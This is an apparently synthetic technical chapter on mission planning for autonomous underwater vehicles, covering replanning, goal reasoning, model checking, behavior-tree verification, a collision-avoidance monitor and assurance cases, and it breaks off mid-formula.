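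Secrecy is an absolute rule for the planner, as it is in the MOOS-IvP modes. Unless the engineers write an exception, the vehicle will miss a reporting deadline rather than surface near a ship.

The commander has to approve the model as well as the goals, because the model determines what the planner may do to achieve them. Writing the goals may also take more skill than it seems. Bernard and colleagues admit that preparing the file of goals for Deep Space 1 was a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. They recommended simpler tools so that mission staff could do it.

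The planner still lacks the purpose of the patrol, so it would keep scheduling days in the deep channel after the submarines had moved to another. If it had the broader goal of detecting submarines that leave the strait, it would need a model of both channels and a way to estimate which one a submarine would use. Another option is software that changes the goals.

### When the model is wrong

A planner can follow every rule and still produce a bad plan if its model is wrong. In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*, Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) point out that planners need simplified models, so the best plan under the model may be unreliable at sea.

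Missing rules are particularly dangerous because the planner may select actions that those rules would have prohibited. If the model records that resting on the seabed saves energy but has no rule about fishing grounds, the planner may rest the vehicle where trawlers drag their nets. A human officer would probably see the problem without a written rule.

A rule that is too strict can leave the planner with no plan. If the model requires an hour at the surface with no ship within 3 kilometers for every report, and a ship passes that close every 40 minutes, the vehicle will never report, even if it needs only five minutes to transmit.

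About 45 percent of the problem reports on Remote Agent's planner concerned its model, and less than 10 percent concerned its reasoning software. Many problems appeared in the last four months before the flight. In most of these, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed, partly because its testers had assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when some turns took more than an hour. Parts of the model also interacted in unexpected ways because their builders had made different assumptions.

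Remote Agent's planner, executive and diagnosis program each had a separate model of the spacecraft, so the models could contradict one another. T-REX's reactors share one model, which makes such contradictions less likely. But a mistake in the shared model can affect every reactor, and no reactor has an independent model that would expose it.

The rule that observations override expectations protects against only some of these errors. Suppose a vehicle is 500 kilometers from home and its model predicts a speed of 0.8 meters per second, but growth on the hull has cut the real speed to 0.7. The planner allows 7.2 days for the trip, plus a 10 percent energy reserve. The trip would take 8.3 days, so if the vehicle draws the same power throughout, it runs out of energy about 19 kilometers from home.

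Each position fix would correct the planner's record of where the vehicle is, but the next plan would still assume 0.8 meters per second and again be too optimistic. Engineers can have the software estimate the speed from the last few days of travel and update the model. The vehicle would then be more likely to get home, but its model would differ from the one the commander approved.

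## Replanning and changing goals at sea

When growth on the hull slows a vehicle, its software can respond in three ways. It can run the motor harder and keep to the plan. It can make a new plan for the same goals, for example by leaving the patrol area two days early. It can also adopt a goal that nobody entered before launch, such as removing the growth. A commander might accept any of these responses, but must decide before launch which to allow.

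### Three kinds of freedom

| What the software may do | Example from the strait patrol | How the patrol could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a step | Rise from 80 meters to 50 to hear better | A ship detects the vehicle more easily |
| Replan for the same goals | Take a longer route around a fishing fleet and arrive two days late | A submarine leaves during those two days |
| Choose new goals | Move to another channel after a long silence | The silence had another cause, and the vehicle leaves the right channel |

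Planners can approve a range for an adjustment, such as any speed from 0.6 to 0.9 meters per second, but small adjustments within that range can still add up. Speeding up from 0.7 to 0.8 meters per second takes about 50% more propulsion power, and after a week at the higher speed the vehicle may lack the energy for the rest of its plan.

Replanning keeps the commander's goals, but the vehicle can't always achieve all of them. Dropping a goal falls between replanning and goal reasoning, because the software chooses among goals the commander approved and doesn't add any. The software can still defeat the commander's purpose if it drops the most important goal. Adding a goal is riskier because the commander may never have considered it, but a new goal may be the only way to serve that purpose after the situation changes.

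### Britain's case for replanning

In January 2003, the UK's Ministry of Defence began the Battlespace Access Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (BAUUV) research program, which looked at missions from about 2010 onward. *Battlespace access* (Singh, 2005) lists autonomy for long, flexible missions among the main technology gaps. *Autonomous AUV Mission Planning and Replanning*, by Woodrow, Purry and colleagues, describes the replanning software. Employees of the prime contractor, Systems Engineering & Assessment, wrote both papers.

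The military case for letting a vehicle replan at sea is that the mission, the vehicle or the sea may differ from what planners assumed before launch, and a threat or an opportunity may change what the vehicle should do with its remaining time. The navy expected to have too few people and too little contact with the vehicle to rely on supervisors to correct the plan.

The software compares energy use and progress with the plan and replans when they differ significantly. It can also replan after an unexpected event or when the operator changes the goals. The planner first chooses and orders the goals using rough resource estimates that ignore the time of day. It then works out each task in detail and revises the order if the detailed estimates don't fit. For example, a transit that seemed to need 10 percent of the battery might need 14 percent against the tide, so the planner might move it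 to a later hour.

Currents near a coast can run as fast as the vehicle. With the current behind it, the vehicle may do best near the surface, and against the current it may do better at depth or on a longer route. The transit planner compares routes by a weighted cost,

*C* = *aE* + *bT* + *cP* + *dD*,

where *E* is energy, *T* is time, *P* is physical risk and *D* is the risk of detection. The user sets the weights *a* to *d*, which Woodrow and colleagues call the vehicle's "personality". If one route takes 10 kilowatt-hours with a 4 percent risk of detection, and another takes 14 with a 1 percent risk, the planner prefers the second only if avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth more than 1.33 kilowatt-hours.

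In a simulated test, the software planned for four goals and rejected a fifth, which had a lower priority and needed more energy than the vehicle had. In another example, the energy-saving route crossed shallow water and a more cautious one went around it. These results show that the software could make the intended trade-offs, but not how often it would make a bad one. The team planned a trial on a real vehicle, RAUVER, for spring 2006.

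Whether rejecting the fifth goal was right depends on its purpose. If the first four goals were to record sound in four places and the fifth was to send the recordings, the vehicle would complete four of its five goals but deliver no data. The BAUUV interface let users give each goal a value and link it to other goals, so a careful user could have prevented this. But a user might also have undervalued the transmission because it took only a few minutes.

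### A lake trial with a missing rudder

*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* tested replanning on a real vehicle in a lake. After a rudder fault, a language model proposed a wider, slower turn. The engineers had removed the rudder before launch and chosen a first route with a turn too tight for the damaged vehicle, so they knew it would go off course. The vehicle stayed within 30 centimeters of the surface and was connected by a mobile phone network to the language model, which ran on shore. A submerged vehicle would have to carry the model on board, which the engineers leave to future work.

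The software requested a new plan when the vehicle had been more than 3 meters off its route for five readings in a row, or about half a second. In the run with a healthy rudder, the vehicle strayed by up to 2.8 meters, so a slightly stronger disturbance might have triggered a needless replan. Planners have to set this threshold as carefully as an abort trigger, although a needless replan usually does less harm than a needless abort.

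If the checking program keeps rejecting the language model's plans, the vehicle slows down and holds its last valid heading. That may be reasonable for a minute on a lake, but in a strait it would eventually take the vehicle into shallow water or out of its patrol area.

### Goal-driven autonomy, step by step

Aha (2018) writes in *Goal Reasoning* that goal reasoning is most useful when operators are out of reach and nobody can list the right goal for every situation. Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed a simple five-step model of goal reasoning called goal-driven autonomy.

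1. Form an expectation. The planner produces a series of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and, for each one, a range of states χ₁, …, χₙ that it expects afterward. After one leg of a survey, for example, it might expect the vehicle to be within 50 meters of a waypoint with no ships nearby.
2. Detect a discrepancy. After each action *aᵢ*, the software compares what the sensors report with χᵢ.
3. Explain it. The software looks for an event that could have caused the difference, such as the arrival of a ship.
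4. Propose a goal that responds to the explanation, such as moving away.
5. Choose among the new and existing goals, usually by priority, and plan for the one selected.

A discrepancy does not always require a new goal. In *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta and Gogineni distinguish an anomaly, where the observed state differs from the expected one, from a problem, which is an anomaly the vehicle needs to deal with. An unexpected ship passing at a safe distance may be an anomaly but not a problem.

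In principle, this method could help with the strait patrol's hardest case, in which the submarines switch to another channel. It works only if someone has given the software an expectation that the vehicle will hear a submarine within a certain time. If submarines leave at random, on average twice a week, and the vehicle hears every one, the chance of hearing none in 10.5 days is *e*⁻³, about 5 percent. The software could treat a silence that long as a discrepancy.

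The software would then have to work out why it has detected no submarines. If they may be using the other channel, the vehicle should move. If they may have stayed in port, it should stay where it is. If the sonar may have failed, it should test the sonar or go home. Listening longer in the same place would not distinguish the first two cases, so the software might need a temporary goal of listening in the other channel for a few days. The commander would have to accept the gap in coverage.

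### The Chesapeake Bay tests

Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) tested goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle that meets a possibly hostile surface vessel during a survey. *Special issue on goal reasoning*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried their work, says that, to its editors' knowledge, this was the first example of the approach running on an underwater vehicle. The researchers used a 19-kilogram Iver2 and ran the goal-reasoning software on a single-core processor. The software sent its decisions to MOOS-IvP, which steered the vehicle.

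The vehicle had three goals: to reach the start of the survey, complete the survey and return to its launch point. The researchers simulated a surface vessel, including its engine noise and, in some trials, sonar pings as if it were hunting for the vehicle. When there was only engine noise, the software treated it as a discrepancy and inferred that a vessel was within range, but proposed no new goal. When there were pings, it classified the vessel as hostile and gave high priority to retreating to a "safe point". When the pings stopped, it inferred that the vessel had left, and the vehicle resumed its survey.

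The software responded correctly in all 25 trials in which the researchers also simulated the vehicle. They then ran six trials with the real vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, three of them with a hostile vessel, and it responded correctly in all six. These missions were short and took place in calm water, with the vehicle at the surface or 0.75 meters down. Three hostile encounters are limited evidence of reliability, because software that responded wrongly 30 percent of the time would still get three in a row right about a third of the time.

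The trials are good evidence that a small vehicle's computer can run all five steps at sea, but weak evidence that the vehicle could recognize a threat, because the software received sounds already labeled as engine noise or pings. Depth sounders on harmless ships also ping, and a hostile ship may listen silently. An opponent who learned the rule could keep the vehicle away from the area by pinging occasionally.

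A scripted branch could have produced the same behavior by sending the vehicle to the safe point when it detected pings and resuming the survey when they stopped. Aha acknowledges that if designers can specify a goal for every situation, goal reasoning reduces to looking up the answer, and this test came close to that. The rule also put the vehicle's safety ahead of the survey. That would suit a secret patrol, but if the vehicle were looking for mines in the path of a waiting convoy, the commander might prefer to risk the vehicle.

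### Counting the cost to the rest of the mission

The Chesapeake Bay software chose the most important goal of the moment without estimating the resources it would use. A vehicle might therefore investigate a ship and then lack the power to finish its survey. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Wilson and Aha, 2021) replaced this method with one that chooses among whole sequences of goals.

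Each task *T* has a reward *r*(*T*) and several costs *cⱼ*(*T*), such as time and risk, which include the trip from the previous task. The commander sets a budget *Bⱼ* for each cost. The software looks for the set and order of tasks with the largest total reward, Σ *r*(*T*), such that

Σ *cⱼ*(*T*) < *Bⱼ* for every *j*.

Mathematicians call this an orienteering problem, after the sport in which competitors choose which checkpoints to visit. Here, how much of the budgets a task uses depends on when it is done. Surveying an area may be risky while a ferry crosses it and safe an hour later, so the order of tasks affects which ones fit. The software can also plan to survey a quarter, half or three-quarters of an area.

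Wilson and Aha simulated two vehicles searching for mines in a one-kilometer square of Boston Harbor, with two surface vessels passing through. The vehicles had four hours and a risk budget of 1,000 points. A vehicle gained risk points within 150 meters of a vessel, at a rate that rose steadily to 100 points per second at zero distance. At 75 meters, it would use up the budget in 20 seconds.

The experiment compared six versions that differed in how freely they could change their plans. One made a plan at the start and never changed it. Another could replan but had to keep the same goals in the same order. The other four could choose new sequences of goals, each using a different search method, and reconsidered at least every three minutes.

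The version that never replanned earned the most reward but exceeded the risk budget. The version with fixed goals also exceeded it, but by less. Of the four that could change their goals, only one kept its average risk within the budget, and it earned the second-lowest reward of all six. It used GRASP, which builds a sequence from randomly chosen tasks and then tries to improve it by swapping tasks. Wilson and Aha suspect that the moving vessels kept disrupting its plans before the vehicles could complete them. Allowing a change of plan only when the benefit is large enough might help, much as Neptune's threshold kept RoboWhaler from weaving.

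These were only five simulated missions, and staying within the budget on average does not mean staying within it every time. Real vehicles would probably do worse, because the simulated ones had each vessel's exact position, heading and speed, and could communicate with each other continuously. The commander still has to decide whether 1,000 points is a true limit. If it is, GRASP did best, but if finding mines is worth a higher risk, the plan that never changed may have served the purpose better.

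### When to fix a problem and when to work around it

Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2022), in *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, applied goal-driven autonomy to surveys of tagged fish off the coast of Georgia. They reported that they had so far run it only in simulation. The vehicles they regularly deploy use ordinary control software.

In their simulation, a vehicle has a limited time to find concentrations of fish in a grid of 25 cells. Remoras, fish that cling to larger animals, sometimes attach themselves to the vehicle, and each one halves its speed. The vehicle can try to shake them off by gliding backward, or carry on slowly. With *t* hours left and a removal that takes *c* hours, it covers more ground by stopping to remove one remora only if

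*t* − *c* > *t*/2, or *t* > 2*c*.

If removal takes an hour, it is worthwhile only with more than two hours left.

Kondrakunta and colleagues use a more general rule. When something unexpected happens, the software checks whether the event also affects the next goal on its list. If it does, the software responds to the event. Otherwise, the vehicle moves on to that goal. For example, a remora slows every survey, so the software deals with it, but a blocked passage may affect only one cell, so the vehicle goes to another. In simulations with remoras and currents, the vehicle found the one concentration of fish in 84 of 100 runs using this rule, compared with 62 when it always moved to another listed goal and 67 when it always responded to the event.

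The rule is simple enough for a commander to understand, and it keeps the vehicle working toward the original goals when it can. But it depends on correctly estimating which goals an event affects. On the strait patrol, a ship waiting near the channel might seem to affect only that day's listening when it is actually there to search for the vehicle.

### Goals hidden in costs

Some researchers doubt that a vehicle needs a separate part that reasons about goals. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that goal-driven autonomy depends on handwritten goals and rules. They would give the software one goal, to minimize cost, and let a good planner work out the rest.

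Their planner imagines *N* possible versions of the current situation, for example with hidden submarines in different places. For each action *a*, it calculates the average cost

*Q*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σ [*c*(*sᵢ*, *a*) + *V*(*sᵢ*′)],

where *c* is the immediate cost in situation *sᵢ*, and *V* is the lowest cost it can find over the next few moves from the resulting situation *sᵢ*′. It takes the action with the lowest average and repeats the process after each move.

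McKenney and Ruml tested this planner on a seven-by-seven grid, where a navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. The penalty is 1 point for moving, 40 for losing the navy ship and 80 for losing a cargo ship. The navy ship began to patrol without being told to, because patrolling reduced the expected losses. Over 200 random grids, the planner did better than fixed patrols and simple reactive rules. However, they did not test it against goal-driven autonomy itself, and the planner had unlimited time to compute between moves.

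The argument is strongest where goals compete, because a planner can compare the costs of pursuing each one in the current situation, while a fixed priority can't adapt. But people still have to set the costs. The researchers had already decided which ship to sacrifice when they made a cargo ship twice as valuable as the navy ship. A commander could miss that decision more easily in a table of costs than in a written rule, so reviewers would need to see what the software does in cases that force a choice.

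### Scripts compared with replanning

| | Scripts with branches | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People know the next step for each listed outcome | People know the goals and rules, but not every plan |
| Use of energy | Needs a fixed reserve for bad conditions | Can adjust to the measured battery level and current |
| Response to surprise | Works for events with a branch | Works for events the model can represent |
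| Ease of review | People can read a short script in full | People have to review the model and test many cases |

A script lets a commander approve the actual steps. It also makes it easier for a navy to keep its own submarines clear of the vehicle, because everyone knows where it should be. BAUUV's designers expected the plan on the vehicle and the copy ashore to diverge, and the vehicle was to report its position and progress whenever it had contact. During a silent patrol, the copy ashore could be weeks out of date. Large vehicles still use scripts. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that BAE Systems' extra-large Herne carried out a "pre-programmed" surveillance mission in its first trials, in November 2024.

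Advocates of replanning can reply that a script makes the vehicle's next attempt predictable, but not its result. Replanning can also put spare energy to use. If the trip home takes 25 percent of the battery in mild currents and 40 percent in strong ones, a script has to reserve 40 percent every time. In mild currents, a vehicle that can replan might use the other 15 percent to listen for 15 more days, at 1 percent a day. The risk is that the current could strengthen before the vehicle gets home.

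The strongest results on responding to surprise come from simulated air combat. Aha reports that a team of aircraft whose software could change its goals fought 200 battles against software that former fighter pilots helped design, winning 165 and losing 5. The winning software also had better prediction and planning, so goal changes do not explain the whole margin. An aircraft also has much more information about its opponent than a submerged vehicle would.

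A planner can also generate the branches before launch, so people can inspect them while there is still time to change them. *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information* (2022) describes TraCE, a method that plans different sequences of tasks for different sensor findings and accounts for time limits. People don't have to write each branch by hand, but the branches have the same limits as handwritten ones.

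Designers could also let only human operators change the vehicle's goals. *NemeSys* (2025) describes a system that sends an operator's intent to an underwater vehicle as a compact code, so the vehicle can change its mission without a fast link or a restart. In simulation, decoding the message and replanning used at most 13.2 megabytes of memory, little enough for a small onboard computer. A vehicle on a secret patrol might be able to receive such a code without revealing itself, though only if a transmitter were close enough, but any acknowledgment could give away its position.

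Without such a link, the commander has to decide before launch how much the software may change on its own. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that any change of goals will follow the commander's intent. As a precaution, the commander can limit the software to a list of approved goals, each with its own conditions. For the strait patrol, the commander might allow a move to the second channel after 11 silent days, if the sonar has passed its self-test and the fleet is not due that week. Reviewers could check that rule, but the vehicle would have no approved response if the submarines began using a third channel.

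## Checking a mission plan before launch

People can check a mission plan for errors in several ways before launch, while they can still correct it. The checks cover four different questions, and a plan can pass on three and fail on the fourth.

| Question | Example of a fault | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan well formed? | The file has a word where a depth should be | Comparison with a schema |
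| Is it complete? | A goal has no next step after a failure, or the vehicle lacks a sensor it needs | Ontology and automatic reasoning |
| Does it satisfy stated properties? | Some series of events leads the vehicle to surface beside a warship | Model checking or mathematical proof |
| Does it work in realistic conditions? | A strong current uses up the energy reserve | Simulation and sea trials |

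Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots, which depend on complicated decision-making software and increasingly work where failure is dangerous. A proof can add to tests, which cover only the runs somebody tried, by covering every possible run of a model. However, the model omits most of the conditions at sea.

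### Form and completeness

Missions in AVCL, the Naval Postgraduate School's XML-based language, must follow a schema that defines what may appear where in the file. A program can check a mission against the schema and reject misplaced or missing entries. It would still accept a correctly written order to avoid ships, even if the vehicle cannot detect them.

To catch faults of that kind, the school's researchers built a mission ontology. They wrote it in OWL, a standard language for stating facts and rules in a form that software can reason about. Its rules include the following:

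- A mission starts with exactly one goal.
- The vehicle must be able to reach every goal in the mission from the starting goal.
- No goal may follow itself, directly or through other goals.
- Each goal has at most one next goal for each outcome (success, failure or constraint violation).
- A vehicle can perform a mission only if it has the capability for every goal and can identify every constraint.

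A program called a reasoner combines these rules with the facts about a particular mission. For example, the ontology treats "follows" as transitive, so if goal 3 follows goal 2 and goal 4 follows goal 3, goal 4 follows goal 2. If a planner mistakenly sends the vehicle from goal 4 back to goal 2, the reasoner can infer that goal 2 follows itself.

Some of the most useful rules were hard to express. The researchers found no general way in OWL to forbid loops, so a separate program has to apply that rule. They also had trouble stating that a vehicle qualifies if it can identify *every* constraint, and left that problem for later work.

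OWL reasoners also make an open-world assumption, which means they treat an unstated fact as unknown rather than false. If a planner forgets the failure branch for a goal, the reasoner does not detect that it is missing. The rule about next goals does not help, because it allows at most one next goal for each outcome but does not require any. An ordinary program can check that the branching table for the 30-goal patrol has all 90 entries and list any that are blank.

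Completeness of this kind concerns only the goals and outcomes in the plan, not events that nobody foresaw.

### A model checker that also writes the plan

In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) applied model checking to missions for an AUV that must stay underwater for a long time with very limited communication. Their software uses the model checker PAT both to write plans and to check the model the plans are based on.

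Engineers describe each task by the conditions under which it can start and the changes it makes. For example, the vehicle can go to a location only if it has not been there before and has enough energy. Going there changes the vehicle's position, subtracts the energy used and marks the location as visited. PAT searches the possible states for one in which the vehicle has visited every location and reached its recovery point. The series of tasks that leads to that state is the plan.

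A model checker can examine each state once, however many sequences lead to it. This is more practical than reading whole missions, because the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. The number of states can also grow quickly. Ten locations, 100 battery levels and a ship that is either near or far give 2,000 combinations. Adding a counter for 21 days of patrol raises the total to 42,000.

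PAT chooses the plan with the highest score, which combines rewards for completed goals with penalties for using energy and other resources. Bride and colleagues set the reward for reaching the recovery point far above the combined reward for all the survey locations, so if energy runs short, the vehicle should give up part of the survey to reach the recovery point. A commander who would rather lose the vehicle than the survey would need different reward values.

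PAT verified three properties of the example model:

1. No plan takes the vehicle into an obstacle.
2. No plan exhausts the battery during the mission.
3. No plan has the vehicle surface within three units of distance of a hostile vessel.

To check for collisions, PAT looks for any state in which the vehicle and an obstacle have the same coordinates. The property it checks is □*c*, where *c* means that their coordinates differ and □ means "in this state and every later one". PAT found no state that violated *c*.

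The strength of this result depends on how the model represents movement. In the code Bride and colleagues print for going to a location, the vehicle's position changes in a single step from the old location to the new one. Checking only those two positions would miss a rock between them, so the model would also need a rule about the route.

The printed energy rule has a similar weakness. It requires the remaining energy before a trip to be at least as large as the distance, but afterward it subtracts the distance multiplied by the energy used per meter. This works only if the vehicle uses at most one unit of energy per meter. If it used two, it could start a 100-meter trip with 150 units and finish with −50. Checking the battery property would expose the mistake, because the check looks for such a state.

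### Finding goals that conflict

PAT can also detect when a vehicle cannot achieve two goals together. In one example, the vehicle must report its results and avoid contact with a hostile vessel. It can report over an acoustic link if a friendly ship is nearby, but otherwise it has to surface and use a satellite.

When no friendly ship was in range and a hostile vessel was close by, PAT found no way for the vehicle to report while avoiding contact. Bride and colleagues then added a task that moves the vehicle away before it reports, and PAT produced a plan that achieves both goals. The check exposes, before launch, the same conflict between secrecy and warning that remains unresolved in the strait-watching mission.

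The solution depends on the vehicle getting away, which a slow one may be unable to do. If escape always succeeds in the model, PAT will accept a plan that works only when the ship's movements allow the vehicle to escape.

For longer lists of goals, Bride and colleagues suggest a method that finds a minimal group of conflicting goals. The software splits the list in half and tests each half. If one half contains a conflict, the software discards the other half and continues. If neither half contains a conflict by itself, the conflict must involve goals from both, so the software narrows down each half while keeping the other in place. The commander then has to resolve a conflict between two or three goals instead of reviewing twenty.

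### When the battery disagrees with the model

Bride and colleagues tested the system in a simulated mission with three survey areas and 60,000 units of energy. A random current could double the vehicle's energy use for an uncertain period. The model predicted that the first survey would use 14,400 units, but it used 23,284.

The software raised its later energy estimates to 162 percent of the original figures and made a new plan, which kept only the higher-reward area of the two remaining. The vehicle finished that survey early and reached its recovery point.

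The proof about the battery was correct for the model throughout. But if the vehicle had begun the first survey with only 20,000 units, the survey would have been allowed under the model and the battery would have run out. Replanning saved this mission because the error appeared early, while enough energy remained. A planner can protect the last leg of a mission only by keeping a reserve that covers the error in the energy estimate.

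PAT's search also takes time. Bride and colleagues timed it on the type of small, low-power computer that a customized REMUS-100 AUV carries. Choosing the order of five survey areas took 0.16 seconds. When PAT also had to choose where to enter and leave each area, planning took 3.2 seconds for three areas, 40 seconds for four and 291 seconds for five. At its cruising speed of 5.4 kilometers per hour, the REMUS-100 would travel about 436 meters during the longest search.

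One proposal is to use faster planners without giving up the checks. A fast planner generates a plan, and PAT traces that one plan through the verified model. If the plan breaks a rule, the software rejects it and the planner generates another. The accepted plan may not be the best one, but it has the same guarantee as a plan generated by PAT.

### Reading a property aloud

Engineers increasingly organize a robot's decisions in a behavior tree. During a mission, the software repeatedly works down through the tree's branches from the top. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "selector" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds, so engineers usually put the most urgent responses first.

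*Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024) presents a behavior tree for an AUV that searches for a pipeline with sonar, follows it and then returns to photograph it. A branch near the top of the tree makes the vehicle surface and stop the mission if its battery is low or it approaches a restricted zone. The BehaVerify tool translates the tree into a form that a model checker can search.

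Their battery property is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

**G**((batteryLow = 1) ⇒ stationKeepingTask.active)

**G** means "always", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The property therefore means "at every moment, if the battery is low, the station-keeping task is active", where station-keeping is holding position after surfacing.

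Reading it this way raises several questions for the commander:

- The property requires an immediate response, but a vehicle at 80 meters needs time to surface. Replacing the right side with **F**(stationKeepingTask.active), where **F** means "eventually", would allow time. It would also allow the vehicle to wait a week, so the engineers should add a deadline.
- A broken battery sensor might never set the warning to 1. The property would then be true however empty the battery was, because its left side would always be false.
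- On the strait patrol, the property would guarantee that a vehicle with a low battery surfaces and stays in view. The model checker could confirm that the tree behaves as written, but the commander might have preferred the vehicle to move out to sea first.

Aubard and colleagues wrote three more properties to check that the mission makes progress. Each applies at every moment when the vehicle is neither surfacing nor keeping station. One requires the vehicle to be searching, another requires it to be tracking the pipeline, and the third requires it to be steering toward a location. They explain that the vehicle should be doing one of these things.

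As printed, the three properties together require all three activities at once. The vehicle's status can presumably have only one value at a time, so it can satisfy all three properties only by never leaving the surfacing and station-keeping modes. A single property with "or" between the three activities would match the explanation. This mistake is easy to make when writing in symbols but fairly easy to notice when the property is read aloud, so it makes sense for somebody other than the author to read each one to the commander.

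When a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a series of steps that ends in the violation. Engineers use it to repair the tree by hand, then rerun the check. A counterexample can also show that the tree is right and the property is wrong. Aubard and colleagues follow the model check with a simulation of the marina at Leixões, Portugal, that includes the shape of the seabed and what the vehicle's camera would record.

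### The error that returned in space

Remote Agent's flight on Deep Space 1 shows that a useful model check can still miss a serious error. About two years before the flight, NASA researchers modeled part of the executive, the program that turned plans into commands. Using the SPIN model checker, they found five errors in how concurrent tasks shared information.

Errors of this type depend on timing. Suppose a task checks for a message, finds none and goes to sleep until one arrives. If the message comes after the check but just before the task falls asleep, the task misses it and never wakes. If the sender is waiting for a reply, both tasks wait forever, which is called a deadlock. The error can stay hidden through many tests because it occurs only when the message arrives in that tiny interval. Engineers can prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

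The deadlock that kept the engine running during the flight came from the same kind of error that SPIN had found, but in a neighboring part of the executive that the researchers had not modeled. A submerged vehicle with the same fault would need another program, such as MOOS-IvP's standby helm, to detect that the executive had stopped responding.

The earlier check found real errors in the part of the code it covered. Its results also gave the engineers a pattern to look for elsewhere in the code, and searching for a pattern often takes much less work than building another model.

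### A safety monitor that cannot deadlock

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe the Last Response Engine, a safety monitor for a maintenance AUV. Its designers considered an enclosed pond, where the vehicle could hit an obstacle or make a splash that endangers people and equipment at the edge. The monitor sits between the autopilot and the operator, who may be a person or a navigation program. The autopilot accepts instructions only from the monitor, so a deadlock in the monitor could leave the vehicle without guidance as it approached a wall.

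The monitor has four modes:

| Mode | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Operator control | Passes the operator's instructions to the autopilot |
| Main operating | Controls the vehicle at up to full speed |
| High caution | Slows the vehicle to 0.1 meters per second near an obstacle |
| Collision avoidance | Steers the vehicle away from an obstacle |

Before the mode can change from operator control to main operating, the monitor must receive a request and the vehicle must be moving at no more than 0.1 meters per second. The vehicle must also be more than 7.5 meters from any moving obstacle, more than 0.3 meters from any fixed one (the model lists these distances without units, presumably meters), and outside the zones where autonomous operation is forbidden. The mode changes from main operating to high caution without a request when the vehicle is moving and comes too close horizontally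 to a fixed obstacle.

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, report a proof that the monitor cannot deadlock. They used Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. In essence, a model of this kind is free of deadlock if at least one operation is possible in every state it can be in. If *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the conditions for its *n* operations, the proof has to establish that, for every such state *s*,

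*g*₁(*s*) or *g*₂(*s*) or … or *g*ₙ(*s*).

Isabelle calculated the condition for the whole model, and an automatic tool found the rest of the proof. The final step relies on the monitor always being in one of its listed modes, which lets Isabelle check each mode separately.

The model checker that Yan and colleagues use for similar properties could not do this directly, because the monitor's model includes quantities, such as speed and distance, that can take infinitely many values. Engineers could make the model finite by allowing only certain values, but they might miss a gap. Suppose one operation is possible at speeds up to 0.1 meters per second and another at 0.2 or above. A model that allows only multiples of 0.1 has no deadlock, but the real vehicle could get stuck at 0.15. Attempting a proof over all real numbers would expose the gap.

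A proof that the monitor is free from deadlock shows only that it can always take some action. That action may still be wrong, too late or based on a false sonar reading. For example, the proof would remain valid if someone changed the high-caution speed from 0.1 to 1 meter per second.

### How a proof becomes part of a safety argument

An assurance case is a structured document that can include a proof as part of a larger argument. It starts with a claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate in this pond", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also records the argument's assumptions. Safety standards in several industries require assurance cases.

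Wei and colleagues present part of the case for the Last Response Engine. They claim that when the monitor detects a fixed obstacle nearby, it will switch to high caution and command the autopilot to slow to 0.1 meters per second. Three smaller claims support this: the model contains the necessary mode changes, entering high caution triggers the command to slow down, and the monitor cannot deadlock.

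The argument also requires the sensors to detect the obstacle and the autopilot to follow commands, and other parts of the assurance case must supply evidence for both. It assumes that the operator is not in control at the time. Wei and colleagues did not develop the argument that the real software behaves like the model, which they expected to include software testing. They state that proving properties of a model is never enough by itself.

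Evidence about hardware can take the form of a calculation. For part of the power supply to the vehicle's proximity sensor, Wei and colleagues list the failure rate of each component. The safety-related ones have a combined rate of 129 failures per billion hours. Of these, 8.5 would violate a safety goal without a safety mechanism catching them, so the score is

1 − 8.5 / 129 ≈ 93 percent,

which is above the example target of 90 percent. One of the safety mechanisms catches 99 percent of memory failures in a microcontroller. If it caught only 90 percent, the score would fall to about 86 percent and the evidence would no longer support the claim.

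Their software can repeat such calculations and proofs when someone changes the design. In a demonstration, they deliberately introduced an error, and the software marked the affected evidence as failed. Repeating the checks matters for vehicles that receive new software between missions, because a proof about an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

Yan and colleagues automated more of the work of turning requirements into evidence. An engineer enters a requirement in restricted English, such as "The property deadlock_free(Movement) shall always be true", where "Movement" is a component. The software turns it into a formal statement, selects the appropriate tool to check it and adds the result to the assurance case. People took about 5 to 10 minutes to structure a requirement. For the underwater vehicle, the software took less than 0.7 seconds to generate the formal statement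 and add the result, not counting the proof.

A test of the translation compared its formal statements with ones that experts had written independently. Both versions passed or failed in the same cases. This is good evidence that the translation is accurate for the requirements tested, but the models were fairly small, and the software cannot check whether a requirement is the one the commander needs.

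### Ranking plans in a detailed simulation

Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues make up for the planner's simplified model by generating several plans and trying each one in a more detailed simulation. In their example, an AUV has to inspect underwater tanks, and the shortest route passes through a narrow gap.

They vary how strongly the planner avoids risk with a number γ between 0 and 1. The planner values a total reward *R* at

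*u*(*R*) = −γ^*R*,

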